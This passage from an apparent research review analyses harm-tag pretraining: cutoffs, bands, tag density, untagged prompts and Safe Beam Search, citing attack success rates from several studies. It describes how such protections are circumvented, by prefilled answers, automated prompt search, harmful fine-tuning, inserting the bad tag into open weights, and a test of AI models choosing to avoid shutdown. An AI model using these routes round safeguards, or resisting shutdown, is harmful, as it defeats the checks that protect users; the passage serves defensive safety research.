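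A quantile often fails on scores like these. Suppose that 80% of sentences contain no personal data and that a developer wants to flag the top 30%. The cutoff would be the 70th percentile, which is 0. Flagging every sentence at or above 0 would flag the whole corpus, and flagging only those above 0 would flag 20%, so no cutoff gives 30%. A random draw among the tied sentences, like the one in *Follow the Gradient*, would add the remaining 10% of the corpus, but it would give the bad token to one in eight sentences without personal data, and a third of the flagged text would be clean.

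A target below 20% avoids the ties, but it can make a sentence's tag depend on its length. A phone number in a sentence of 40 characters gives a score of 0.025, and the same number in a sentence of 200 characters gives 0.005. If the quantile puts the cutoff at 0.01, the short sentence gets the bad token and the long one gets the good token, even though both reveal the same phone number. With a cutoff of 0, both sentences get the bad token.

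Averaging sentence scores over a document makes ties much rarer. If each sentence independently has an 80% chance of scoring zero, a document of 20 sentences has only a 1.2% chance (0.8 to the 20th power) of averaging exactly zero. The true figure would be higher because personal data clusters in certain documents. The rarity of ties may still explain why Korbak and colleagues could use percentiles to filter documents but used a cutoff of 0 to tag sentences.

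### Replacing the classifier

If developers switch to a better classifier partway through a project, a fixed score cutoff can flag a different share of passages. Suppose the new classifier ranks all passages in the same order as the old one but gives each the square of its old score. A passage that scored 0.6 now scores 0.36 and falls below a cutoff of 0.5. A cutoff at the top 5% would still flag the same passages, because a quantile depends only on the ranking.

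Small differences between versions of a classifier can change which token many sentences get. Hanu warns in *Detoxify* that the copies of the classifier on Hugging Face give different results from the original library. If one version scored sentences just 0.0001 lower, a cutoff of 0.00056 would put the good token on about 30% of them instead of 5%, according to the table of deciles. A shift of that size would make little difference at a cutoff of 0.5.

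To carry a cutoff over to a new classifier, developers can score the same random sample with both versions and choose the new cutoff that flags the same share as the old one. This keeps the tagged share the same, but not necessarily the tagged passages. If each classifier flags 1,000 of 20,000 passages and they agree on 600, 400 passages lose the tag and 400 others gain it. A model trained on the old tags in the first half of training and the new ones in the second half has to learn two meanings for one token. Scoring the whole corpus again before training starts is safer, and developers who can't do that should at least read some of the passages on which the classifiers disagree.

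### Estimating a quantile from a sample

Tagging requires a score for every passage in any case, so developers who finish scoring before training starts can read off the exact quantile. They need an estimate only if they tag new text as it arrives. They then score n random passages and set the cutoff so that a fraction s of the sample lies at or above it. When they apply this cutoff to the full corpus, the flagged share typically misses the target by about

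√(s(1 − s) / n)

If the target is 5%, the flagged share will typically be off by 0.7 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 passages and by 0.2 points with a sample of 10,000, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The error is larger relative to the target for rare harms. If the target is 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 sampled passages lie above the cutoff, so the flagged share will typically be off by about a third of its intended size.

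The formula assumes that the passages are independent draws from the whole corpus. Passages from the same document tend to have similar scores, so 10,000 passages from 500 documents give developers much less information than 10,000 passages from different documents. A sample from the first few files of a crawl can also miss whole sources. And if the target is a share of tokens, long passages need to count for more than short ones.

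### Several bands instead of one cutoff

Developers can also divide the scores into several bands and give each band a tag. Korbak and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind, Quark (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tunes a pretrained model. The model generates samples, a scorer rates them, and the procedure sorts them by reward into quantiles, each with its own token. The model then trains on the samples with these tokens in front, under a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the cycle repeats. At inference, the prompt includes the token of the best quantile. Quantiles suit this setting because the model's samples should improve during training, so the worst bands could run out of new examples if the cutoffs were fixed scores.

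The ten-band model that kejian trained applies a similar idea to pretraining. It has the architecture of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and was trained from scratch on 2.8 billion tokens. It was released without results, so we can't tell from it whether ten tags work better than two.

Its thresholds do show a weakness of quantile bands. Most text is harmless, so bands of equal size use most of their tags to subdivide harmless text. Nine of the ten tags separate sentences whose probability of toxicity is about 0.01 or less. The tenth covers everything from 0.01 to 0.9992, so a mildly rude remark and a violent threat get the same tag. The model with "log5" in its name has four bands, labelled aligned, fine, substandard and misaligned. If the percentiles in the table are right, the misaligned band covers about 70% of all sentences. Narrow bands at the harmful end would make better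 use of the tags, for example the most harmful 1%, the next 4%, the next 15% and the remaining 80%. Developers could also place the borders at fixed scores such as 0.1 and 0.5.

Bands let developers postpone the choice of a cutoff until inference. Suppose a model has learned ten equal bands, numbered from 1 for the safest to 10. Without any preceding text, the distribution of text in the safest half of the corpus is the average of five distributions:

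p(x | bands 1 to 5) = [p(x | 1) + p(x | 2) + … + p(x | 5)] / 5

A developer can therefore imitate a cutoff at the median by choosing one of the first five tags at random for each new text. To imitate a stricter cutoff, the developer can choose from fewer tags, without retraining. If the prompt already contains text, the tags should not be chosen with equal probability, because some openings are much more likely to continue in one band than in another.

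With more bands, each tag gets fewer examples, and errors in the scores move many passages into a neighbouring band. A tag can also look more precise than it is. In the version of their method that writes out a score, Prabhumoye and colleagues used only two values. Every sample they labelled as toxic received "toxicity: 0.5", even if Perspective had given it 0.8, and every non-toxic sample received "toxicity: 0.1". There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on these labels to respond to "toxicity: 0.3" with text of intermediate toxicity.

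## How do the cutoff and the amount of tagging affect safety and capability?

Tagging has sharply reduced harmful output in models from 124 million to 8.3 billion parameters, usually with little loss of capability. There is much less evidence on how to choose the cutoff and the amount of tagging. Researchers have compared a few cutoffs, three levels of coverage and a handful of insertion rates, mostly in small models and with different measures of safety.

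### Tagging compared with ordinary pretraining

Korbak and colleagues ran the first controlled test, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The models had to avoid toxic text, avoid personal data or follow a Python style guide. For each task, the researchers compared ordinary pretraining with tagging, filtering and three methods that change the training objective.

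Safety was measured as the average toxicity score of 4,096 short texts generated by each model. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, about a thirteenth as high. The conditionally pretrained model's score was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further.

To measure capability, they checked how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, or of a related model, Codex, for code:

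divergence = average of log [p(x) under GPT-3 / p(x) under the model], over texts x written by GPT-3

The divergence is zero for a model that matches GPT-3 exactly, and it grows as the model assigns lower probability to GPT-3's text. On toxicity, tagging had the lowest harm score and the lowest divergence of the five methods that used harm scores. On personal data and code, no method beat tagging on both measures. Filtering produced the cleanest code, but it lost more capability than any other method on both of these tasks.

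Divergence is an imperfect measure because GPT-3 had ordinary pretraining, so a model can score worse for avoiding things GPT-3 would write. Korbak and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks. The tagged toxicity model averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary one, and the tagged personal-data model averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1. Both differences are about the size of the variation between repeat runs. On a test of writing working code, the tagged model scored clearly lower than the ordinary one.

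The tagged models also held up better when another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that provoke bad output. The most effective prompts against the ordinary toxicity model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged one. On personal data, however, the worst prompt produced a higher score from the tagged model (0.058 against 0.036), although the tagged model's average over all the prompts was lower. Scores kept rising through the tenth round, so a longer search would probably have found more effective prompts.

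Prabhumoye and colleagues tested much larger models. They gave each model about 100,000 prompts, generated 25 continuations per prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. The table covers the models they trained on 150 million samples, about 300 billion tokens. In the "written statement" column, the training text included statements about toxicity, and the prompt included a statement that a non-toxic post would follow. For the filtered models, the researchers replaced training samples that scored 0.5 or more with non-toxic ones.

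| Parameters | Toxicity, ordinary | Toxicity, filtered | Toxicity, written statement | Benchmark accuracy, ordinary | Benchmark accuracy, written statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 54.4% | 53.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 64.9% | 65.3% |

The benefit did not shrink with model size, although the version that wrote out a score did slightly worse, with a toxicity probability of 0.16 at 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks barely changed. The benchmark prompts contained no statement, so these accuracies reflect the effect of the training but not of the statement itself. In a separate test, in which models turned structured data into sentences, including the statement made little difference.

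At 8.3 billion parameters, adding labels raised a model's average score on four tests of recognising offensive text from 54.7 to 61.7. Filtering out the toxic samples instead raised it to 61.0, so the labels can't be the main explanation for the improvement, though Prabhumoye and colleagues had expected them to teach the model this skill.

In both projects, the classifier that labelled the training text also scored the output. An insult that the classifier misses gets the good token in training and then counts as harmless in the test. Developers who use these scores to choose a cutoff can't tell whether the model has become safer or has just learned to produce harmful text that the classifier misses. Having people read a few hundred outputs, or using a second classifier, would be a useful check.

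### Moving the cutoff

Korbak and colleagues also trained models at several cutoffs, for both tagging and filtering. With a stricter cutoff, fewer segments got the good token under tagging, and filtering removed more documents. They published the results only as a plot of the trade-off between safety and capability, and their text doesn't describe a trend or give figures for the cutoffs they rejected. Readers therefore can't use the plot to derive a general rule, such as how much capability falls when the share of good segments is halved.

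Their final tagging cutoffs are more informative. These were strict in all three tasks, so strict cutoffs did well on their two measures. For toxicity, only about 5% of sentences got the good token, while they report that filtering kept about 25% of documents. The comparison is rough because one figure counts sentences and the other counts documents.

Tagging can plausibly tolerate a stricter cutoff than filtering because it keeps every document. Korbak and colleagues gave every method the same budget of training tokens, so a filtered model had to train repeatedly on whatever was left. If documents are equally long, keeping half of them means training on each one twice, and keeping a quarter means training on each one four times. A tagged model trains on the whole corpus once at any cutoff, and only the labels change.

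A stricter cutoff still has a cost for tagging. Let g be the share of text with the good token. For a single segment without any preceding text, a model that has learned the tags perfectly gives

p(x | good) = p(x) / g if x is below the cutoff, and 0 otherwise

With g = 5%, a model that learned the tagging rule perfectly would make every segment below the cutoff 20 times as likely and the other 95% of text impossible. Much of what people want from a language model is in that 95%. Real models learn the rule imperfectly, which helps here. Most sentences have nearly identical toxicity scores, so it is hard for a model to learn to distinguish the safest 5% from the next 50%. Korbak and colleagues still found that text from the tagged models was less varied than text from ordinary ones, which is consistent with the good token covering a narrow part of the corpus.

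Prabhumoye and colleagues never varied their tagging cutoffs. That leaves only one test of the cutoff among the best-known experiments on harm tags. It used very small models, and its numbers were not published.

### Labelling more of the harmless text

Prabhumoye and colleagues labeled 90% of the toxic samples in every version but varied the share of non-toxic samples they labeled. The table gives the probability of toxic output when the prompt included the non-toxic label, for models trained on 150 million samples.

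| Non-toxic samples with a statement | Share of the corpus | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3.8% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 17.3% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 31.1% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Higher coverage helped the smaller model a lot. The larger model got most of the benefit from the lowest coverage, which cut the probability from 0.37 to 0.18. When the researchers trained the larger model on only 96 million samples, coverage made almost no difference, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.15. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a label means, but two model sizes are too few to establish that.

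The number of labelled samples doesn't explain the pattern. At 11% coverage, the smaller model's toxicity probability was 0.23 after the shorter run, with about 3.6 million non-toxic statements, and 0.25 after the longer run, with about 5.7 million. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the paper reports no repeat runs that could rule that out.

In the version with written scores, the best coverage depends on which results a developer values. In the smallest setting (357 million parameters and 96 million samples), raising coverage from 11% to 50% and then 90% lowered the toxicity probability from 0.20 to 0.18 and then 0.14, but the average score for recognising offensive text also fell, from 52.6 to 50.1 and then 47.6. Prabhumoye and colleagues called 50% the optimum because it had the best average over all their tests, though a developer who cared only about toxic output would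 choose 90%.

The same study also tried more detailed labels, replacing the two fixed values with each sample's actual score to two decimal places. This lowered the probability of toxic output by only 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed values. (The study's results table lists a 50% reduction for the fixed values in the same setting, so the exact gap is uncertain.) The likely problem, as with many narrow bands, is that each label gets few examples. There is also nothing in particular that would lead a model to treat 0.03 and 0.04 as similar.

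These experiments show that a model benefits from training on harmless text labelled as harmless, a label that one-sided schemes never apply. Because none of them changed the flagged share, they don't show whether labelling 10% of the corpus as toxic instead of 4% would help.

### How often to repeat a tag

Maini and colleagues varied tag density, inserting warning tokens at 3%, 5% and 10% of a passage's length. The 5% setting had the lowest attack success rate. They suggest that it gives a strong enough signal without interrupting the text too often, but they don't report the three attack success rates, so readers can't tell whether its advantage was clear or due to chance.

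Tag density probably has little effect in long passages. A harmful passage of 2,000 tokens would contain 60, 100 or 200 warnings, depending on the density, and even 60 should be enough to mark the passage as harmful. Density matters more in short passages, which can end up with no tag at all.

Density should also have little direct effect on Safe Beam Search, the procedure that discards the half of candidate texts most likely to lead to a warning. Doubling the density would roughly double the probability of a warning after every candidate, so their ranking would stay the same. Any benefit from a 5% density would have to come from what the model learned in training.

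The researchers didn't vary the cutoff or the flagged share alongside the density, and they tested no density below 3%. The closest they came to testing zero density was in a separate set of results, measured after further training on school mathematics. Attack success was 20.0% for a model trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons without tags, and about 8% for one trained with tags as well. Safe Beam Search may account for part of that difference.

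Safety Reflection Pretraining, a related method from *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), adds labels at regular intervals to all text, harmful or not. It splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, ending at a sentence boundary where possible. After each segment, it inserts a small safety classifier's verdict, which is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. An end-of-text token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop writing after it labels its own output as unsafe.

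The two methods space their labels differently. At 5% density, the first puts a warning about every 20 tokens in flagged passages and none in harmless text. The second, from Li and colleagues, inserts a verdict about every 130 tokens in all text, if a word averages 1.3 tokens. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens with a flagged share of 6%, the first method adds 300 million tokens. The second adds about 770 million verdicts of at least three tokens each, or at least 2.3 billion tokens.

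Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. In one attack, they wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The model trained without verdicts complied 64.2% of the time. The model with verdicts only in pretraining complied 65.5% of the time, so ordinary fine-tuning had removed the benefit. The rate was 17.7% with verdicts only in fine-tuning and 7.5% with verdicts in both stages. The average score on six general benchmarks was 46.8 with verdicts in both stages and 47.6 without any.

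The protection also depends on who controls the model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time if the provider mixed in a few examples with verdicts and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, they succeeded 79.5% of the time.

They tested the interval by training smaller models, with 360 million parameters, on 25 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with. The last two columns are for attacks that automatically search for a string of text that makes the model comply, each on a different set of requests.

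| Longest segment | Answer started by the attacker | Automatic search, DirectHarm4 | Automatic search, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 21.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 200 words | 27.0 | 29.8 | 22.0 |
| 300 words | 39.4 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 words | 33.0 | 6.4 | 23.8 |

Verdicts every 100 words gave the best results on all three tests, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that more frequent verdicts make a model more robust. But verdicts every 1,000 words beat verdicts every 300 words on each test. If only frequency mattered, the 1,000-word interval should have done worst. The results therefore support the choice of 100 words more strongly than they support a general rule that more frequent verdicts increase robustness.

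A longer interval makes verdicts less specific as well as less frequent, because a verdict on 1,000 words gives little indication of which sentence caused it. Many answers are also shorter than 1,000 words, so the model may finish a harmful answer before it reaches a verdict. The researchers used the same interval in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so a developer deciding how often to label pretraining text can't separate the interval's effect in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning.

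### What filtering can and cannot tell us about cutoffs

Filtering studies offer more evidence on cutoffs, but it is indirect because they remove the text that tagging would keep. Prabhumoye and colleagues lowered their filtering cutoff in a model with 357 million parameters and replaced everything they removed with non-toxic samples. The probability of toxic output fell from 0.36 without filtering to 0.29 at a cutoff of 0.5 (4.1% of samples removed), 0.25 at 0.4 (8.1% removed) and 0.23 at 0.35 (somewhere between 8% and 15% removed). Benchmark accuracy stayed between 47.4% and 48.0%, so lowering the cutoff reduced toxicity while barely affecting accuracy, at least when replacement text was available.

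When Anthropic tried a range of cutoffs for filtering weapons information, it found one that reduced harmful knowledge a lot and useful knowledge very little. This suggests that a developer can often lower the cutoff somewhat before losing much useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, reports that a lower cutoff can make even a weak classifier useful.

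For example, suppose a corpus has 20,000 passages, 1,000 of them harmful. A poor classifier might flag 500 harmful passages and 190 harmless ones at a high cutoff, and 900 harmful and 3,800 harmless at a low one.

| | High cutoff | Low cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the unflagged text | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless text flagged | 1% | 20% |
| Harmful share of the flagged text | 72% | 19% |

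The low cutoff is attractive for filtering because it removes most of the remaining harm. It also removes a fifth of the harmless text, but developers may be able to replace that. The last row of the table doesn't matter for filtering, because developers don't train on the flagged text.

With tagging, the model still trains on the flagged text, and at the low cutoff four fifths of the text with the bad token is harmless. The damage from tagging harmless text as bad depends on how developers use the tags. It may be modest in a two-sided scheme where generation always starts from the good token. The model then imitates the unflagged text, which is what a filtered model would have trained on, but it has also learned from the flagged text. Most of the sentences that Korbak and colleagues tagged as bad were ordinary, yet their toxicity model came close to the untagged one on language understanding.

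But that model generated most of its test samples without being given a subject. Suppose a user asks about the symptoms of an overdose, and the classifier has flagged most medical pages about them. A filtered model would have learned little about these symptoms, while a tagged model would have learned the answer mostly under the bad token, even though its prompt begins with the good one. The tagged model might still answer well, or it might drift towards a safer subject. None of these experiments measured which happens as the false-positive rate rises.

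False positives are a more direct problem in a one-sided scheme, because Safe Beam Search always discards half of the candidates. If most warnings in training appeared in news reports and medical advice, the search will discard candidates that resemble them and keep some harmful ones instead. A filtering study can't show this effect, because a model trained on filtered data has no warning token.

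## How does the model behave when the prompt has no tag?

Almost all prompts from ordinary users have no tag, and how a model responds to them depends on which training text was untagged. If every training passage had a tag, an untagged prompt doesn't match the format of the training data. If only harmful passages had tags, a missing tag suggests harmless text. If tags were missing at random, only the content of the prompt indicates which kind of text the model is continuing.

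### Guessing the tag from the prompt

Suppose developers leave the tags off a random part of both the harmful and the harmless text. A model that has learned this corpus well continues an untagged prompt with text x with probability

p(x | prompt) = p(good | prompt) × p(x | prompt, good) + p(bad | prompt) × p(x | prompt, bad)

When the prompt has no tag, the model's behavior is an average of its behavior after each tag, weighted by the chances that text beginning with this prompt is good or bad. A hostile prompt therefore raises the weight on "bad".

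In an invented corpus, 5% of passages are bad. A neutral opening is equally common in good and bad passages, so the weight on "bad" stays at 5%. A hostile opening is 30 times as common in bad passages as in good ones, so it raises the odds of "bad" from 5:95 to 150:95, which is a weight of 61%. The last three columns give the chance of a harmful continuation.

| Prompt | Weight on "bad" | With the good tag | With the bad tag | With no tag |
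|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 1% | 40% | 3% |
| Hostile | 61% | 5% | 80% | 51% |

A model trained on the same corpus without any tags would also produce harmful text 3% and 51% of the time, because removing tags at random doesn't change the mix of untagged text. In theory, then, this kind of tagging gives no protection unless the prompt includes the good tag, which cuts the rate for the hostile prompt from 51% to 5%.

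A two-sided scheme that tags everything gives the model no untagged text to learn from. If the developers let the model generate tags, it will probably generate one at the start of the next sentence and then continue accordingly. A well-trained model would choose "bad" about as often as the weights above suggest, so the result is the same average. If the developers block the tags, the formula no longer predicts anything, because the model never practised continuing text without them. (Korbak and colleagues left the tags off 1% of sentences, so their models had a little practice.)

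### What a missing warning implies

In a one-sided scheme, untagged text is mostly harmless, but it includes the harmful text the classifier missed. In the earlier example of 20,000 passages, the loose cutoff left 100 harmful and 18,050 harmless passages untagged. The odds that an untagged passage is harmful are therefore about 1 to 180, compared with 1 to 19 for the whole corpus.

A short untagged prompt is less reassuring than this if developers insert tags at random positions. At a tag density of 5%, a flagged passage has a 36% chance of having no tag in its first 20 tokens, so many untagged openings belong to passages with a tag further on. The table gives the chance that a passage is harmful given its opening. It assumes that harmful passages begin in similar ways whether or not they were flagged, and that harmless passages do too.

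| Opening | No tags in training | 20 tokens without a warning | 100 tokens without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times as common in harmful text | 61% | 41% | 15% |
| 1,000 times as common in harmful text | 98% | 96% | 85% |

The missing warning has a large effect on how the model responds to an ambiguous prompt, especially a long one. The effect is small when the prompt is openly hostile, because the classifier most likely just missed plainly harmful text that has no warning. Real classifiers miss subtle harm more often than open abuse, so the 85% figure may be too high.

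With ordinary decoding, the model can also generate a warning token and then continue in the style of the harmful text that followed warnings in training. Generation doesn't stop at the token unless the developers add a rule to stop it there.

### Do any published scores show the untagged default?

The main toxicity result from Korbak and colleagues doesn't show how the model behaves without a tag, because they generated those samples from a good token. It's unclear whether their adversarial tests also used a good token, since the formula for those tests includes only the adversarial prompt. They probably did, because the general rule in the paper is to start from one.

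Some of the text in their samples is untagged, because the toxicity models couldn't generate any more tags after the first. Only the first sentence of each sample had one. Samples could be up to 128 tokens long, enough for several sentences, and average toxicity was still very low. The effect of one good token seems to last beyond its own sentence.

The evidence on capability is better, because Prabhumoye and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy with unlabelled prompts. However, most samples in their training corpus also had no label, so the result may not carry over to a scheme that tags every sample.

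### Safe Beam Search on an untagged prompt

Maini and colleagues tested harmful requests in untagged prompts, using both ordinary decoding and Safe Beam Search. The search drops the half of the candidate texts most likely to lead to a warning, then keeps the most probable of the rest (called beams), up to a fixed number. It therefore needs no tag in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "The dog next door barks all night, so I will" and the search keeps two beams. The numbers are invented.

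| Next word | Probability | Probability of a warning after it |
|---|---|---|
| poison | 25% | 4.2% |
| talk | 20% | 0.1% |
| call | 15% | 0.2% |
| shoot | 12% | 3.9% |
| buy | 10% | 0.3% |
| kill | 8% | 4.5% |

An ordinary beam search would keep "poison" and "talk", the two most probable words. Safe Beam Search first discards "poison", "shoot" and "kill", then keeps "talk" and "call".

The rule is relative, so it keeps half of the candidates even if all of them are harmful. It also takes a lot of computation. Sam and colleagues ran it with 10 beams, and if each beam had 10 possible next tokens, the model would have to check 100 texts for every token of the answer.

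A simpler rule is to stop whenever the model generates a warning. Sam and colleagues counted the answers that ended this way separately when they tested Safe Beam Search on harmless requests, and they suggest that a deployed system could replace such answers with a standard refusal. If a model has learned to insert warnings at exactly 5% of positions in harmful text, ordinary sampling would produce at least one warning in 64% of 20-token harmful answers and 99.4% of 100-token ones. Developers would have to hold back each answer until it was complete, because the first warning could come late.

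### Attack rates with and without Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues measured attack success rates straight after pretraining, again after instruction tuning (training on example conversations) that included safety examples, and again after further training on school mathematics problems. "Safety pretraining" in the table means their full combination of tags, rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons.

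| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | Safety pretraining, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model's rate was 28.8%, about two thirds of the standard model's 44% straight after pretraining. With Safe Beam Search, the safety-pretrained model's rate was 11%, and Maini and colleagues use this figure when they write that the standard model's rate is four times as high.

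The tags may not have caused even that improvement. For the model trained on the same package without tags, Maini and colleagues give the 20.0% rate mentioned earlier, measured after the mathematics training. But their chart shows 23.0% for that model, the same rate as safety pretraining with ordinary decoding. If the chart is right, adding tags made no difference without Safe Beam Search. The two 23.0% figures may even come from the same untagged model, in which case the main results include no tagged model with ordinary decoding.

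Safe Beam Search lowered the rate from 23.0% to 8.3%, but the tag may not account for the whole drop. Sam and colleagues, who followed the same evaluation settings, sampled randomly from the ten most probable tokens in their ordinary decoding. Switching to Safe Beam Search therefore replaces random sampling with a search for likely text and also adds the check for warnings. Comparing it with ordinary beam search on the same model would separate the two effects.

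Some evidence suggests that tags change what a model learns internally. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe text using only the activations in a model's last layer. The classifiers did best on models that had trained with tags from the start. A model can therefore distinguish harmful text well and still write it, because ordinary decoding doesn't use the distinction. Safe Beam Search does use it, which would explain why tags seem to matter much more with that method than with ordinary decoding.

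### Short and long prompts

With real text, nobody knows exactly how much a prompt reveals about the tag that belongs to it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* by using artificial sentences. They built each sentence using five levels of grammar rules and chose one of two sets of rules at each level, which gives 32 possible grammars. The metadata, which corresponds to the tag, showed which sets of rules had produced the sentence.

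They compared small models trained with no metadata and with metadata for one, three or all five levels. In the versions with metadata, a random half of the training sentences had it and the other half had blank tokens in its place. This is the random case from the start of this section, with 50% tag coverage.

When tested without metadata, all the models predicted the next token equally well. Their average loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.001 at every position listed. This matches the formula, which implies that a model given an untagged prompt should make the same predictions as one that never saw tags. When the metadata was supplied, the loss fell substantially.

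The results were less consistent when the models had to complete sentences. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence without metadata and checked whether the finished sentence was grammatical.

| Levels of metadata in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
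| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a prompt of five tokens, models trained on three or five levels of metadata almost always failed. With 25 tokens or more, the models with one or three levels did slightly better than the model without metadata, and the model with five levels did about the same. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to read the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, their success was close to chance for the models with three or five levels.

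They explain this with a version of the formula above. A model that often receives the metadata becomes better at continuing a sentence with it, but worse at guessing it from the prompt. The model therefore benefits from what it learned when a long prompt makes the metadata easy to guess, but completes the sentence badly when the prompt is too short to guess from easily.

The models' poor performance on short prompts remains puzzling. Their next-token predictions early in the sentence should also have been worse, but the loss after five tokens was practically identical for all of them. Small differences in prediction could add up, because a single wrong token can make a whole sentence ungrammatical, but they seem a weak explanation for a fall from 81% to zero.

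The problem may be milder for harm tags. A tag with two values is most like one level of metadata, and accuracy with short prompts hardly fell in that case, although the margin of error was 16 percentage points. Higuchi and colleagues also excluded the metadata from the training objective, so their models were never trained to predict it. Korbak and colleagues and Maini and colleagues do train their models to predict tags from the preceding text, and an untagged prompt requires the same prediction. Still, many real questions are only ten or twenty tokens long, so developers should test short prompts separately.

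### A special token for a well-behaved persona

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried a special token for a different purpose. The study pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens to test whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as one. It measured misalignment by describing a situation to the model and having it choose between an acceptable action and one that would serve harmful goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

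In one experiment, researchers introduced a new token during midtraining, a shorter stage after the main part of pretraining. The token appeared only in fictional stories, always in a positive context. When the prompt began with "You are a" followed by the token, the model chose the harmful action somewhat less often than a model trained on unfiltered data. The token reduced harmful choices less than the researchers' main method, which added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations.

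In replies to readers, they suggest that the stories were too diluted. The stories were closer to novels than to articles, and contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the persona should behave. They remain optimistic about the idea because it might let a model learn everything about badly behaved AI systems while taking on an unrelated persona.

This token named a persona rather than marking harmful text, so the result is only loosely relevant to harm tags. The test also put the token in the prompt, so it doesn't show how the model behaves without the token. The synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the training data and improved the model's behaviour with no special token in the prompt. For developers who can't control the prompt, adding such documents may be more useful than adding a token.

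### When the user supplies the bad tag

A tag that can steer a model away from harmful text can also make such text more likely. In this section's first table, adding the bad tag raises the chance of a harmful continuation from 3% to 40% for the neutral prompt and from 51% to 80% for the hostile one. The tag therefore helps an attacker most when the prompt looks innocent.

How much the bad token helps an attacker also depends on the flagged share. The arithmetic is the same as for the good token. If 5% of passages are flagged and there is no preceding text, a perfectly learned bad token makes every flagged passage 20 times as likely. In the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues, a strict cutoff gave about 95% of sentences the bad token, so it should make each of them only about 1.05 times as likely, which is almost no help to an attacker.

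A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep users from adding the tag. Its software can turn everything a user types into ordinary text tokens, including the tag's name, and reserve the special token for the company. But once a company publishes the model's weights, anyone who runs the model can insert the bad tag, remove a good one or turn off Safe Beam Search. The main results of Korbak and colleagues and Maini and colleagues don't include such an attack, so they don't show how much harm the tag would add in practice.

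### Setting the default with a hidden good tag

The simplest way to protect users who send untagged prompts is for the company's software to add the good tag before the model answers, without showing it to the user. This requires a two-sided scheme.

The best place for the hidden tag depends on how the developers tagged the training text. If they put one tag at the start of each document, a good tag followed by hostile text would have been unusual in training, occurring mainly when the classifier missed a harmful document or when a harmless document quoted something hostile. The model could therefore continue a hostile prompt as if it were another missed document, in the same hostile way, just as it could when a warning is missing.

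Tagging individual sentences avoids much of this problem, because the software can put the good tag between the prompt and the answer, so that it applies only to the answer. Training text contains many examples of a harmless sentence following a hostile one, such as a moderator's reply to an insult on a forum. For long answers, the software could insert another good tag before each new sentence, which would match the training text more closely than a single tag at the start.

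### Setting the default with post-training

Developers can also change the default after pretraining by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which it refuses untagged harmful requests. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning with safety examples initially lowered the attack success rate to 1.6% even for the model with standard pretraining, leaving little for safety pretraining to improve.

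The mathematics training then undid most of this reduction. Its data contained nothing harmful, but with ordinary decoding the rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8% for the standard model and from 0.7% to 23.0% for the safety-pretrained model. Maini and colleagues call the increase for their safety-pretrained models marginal, which doesn't fit a rise of 22 percentage points. Both models ended up close to their rates before instruction tuning, 44.1% and 28.8%, though the comparison is rough because the first tests asked the models to complete harmful text and the later ones used direct requests. Even so, the results suggest that post-training suppresses the default from pretraining without replacing it.

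Post-training can also make the model worse at predicting the tag if the fine-tuning data contains no tags, and Safe Beam Search depends on those predictions. Maini and colleagues therefore added the warning token to some of the harmful answers in their instruction-tuning data, using about 10% of the completions from one of their safety datasets. Developers who fine-tune a tagged model would probably need to do the same, but someone who only wants to make the model better at mathematics may not know that the tag exists.

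## What happens when tags are left out at random or introduced late?

Developers may leave the tag off a random fraction of passages throughout training, which is called tag omission, or start tagging only after pretraining has begun. Omission gives the model practice with untagged text, but in a one-sided scheme it also puts more harmful passages among the untagged ones. A late start gives the model less time to learn what the tag means.

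### Leaving tags off 1% of sentences

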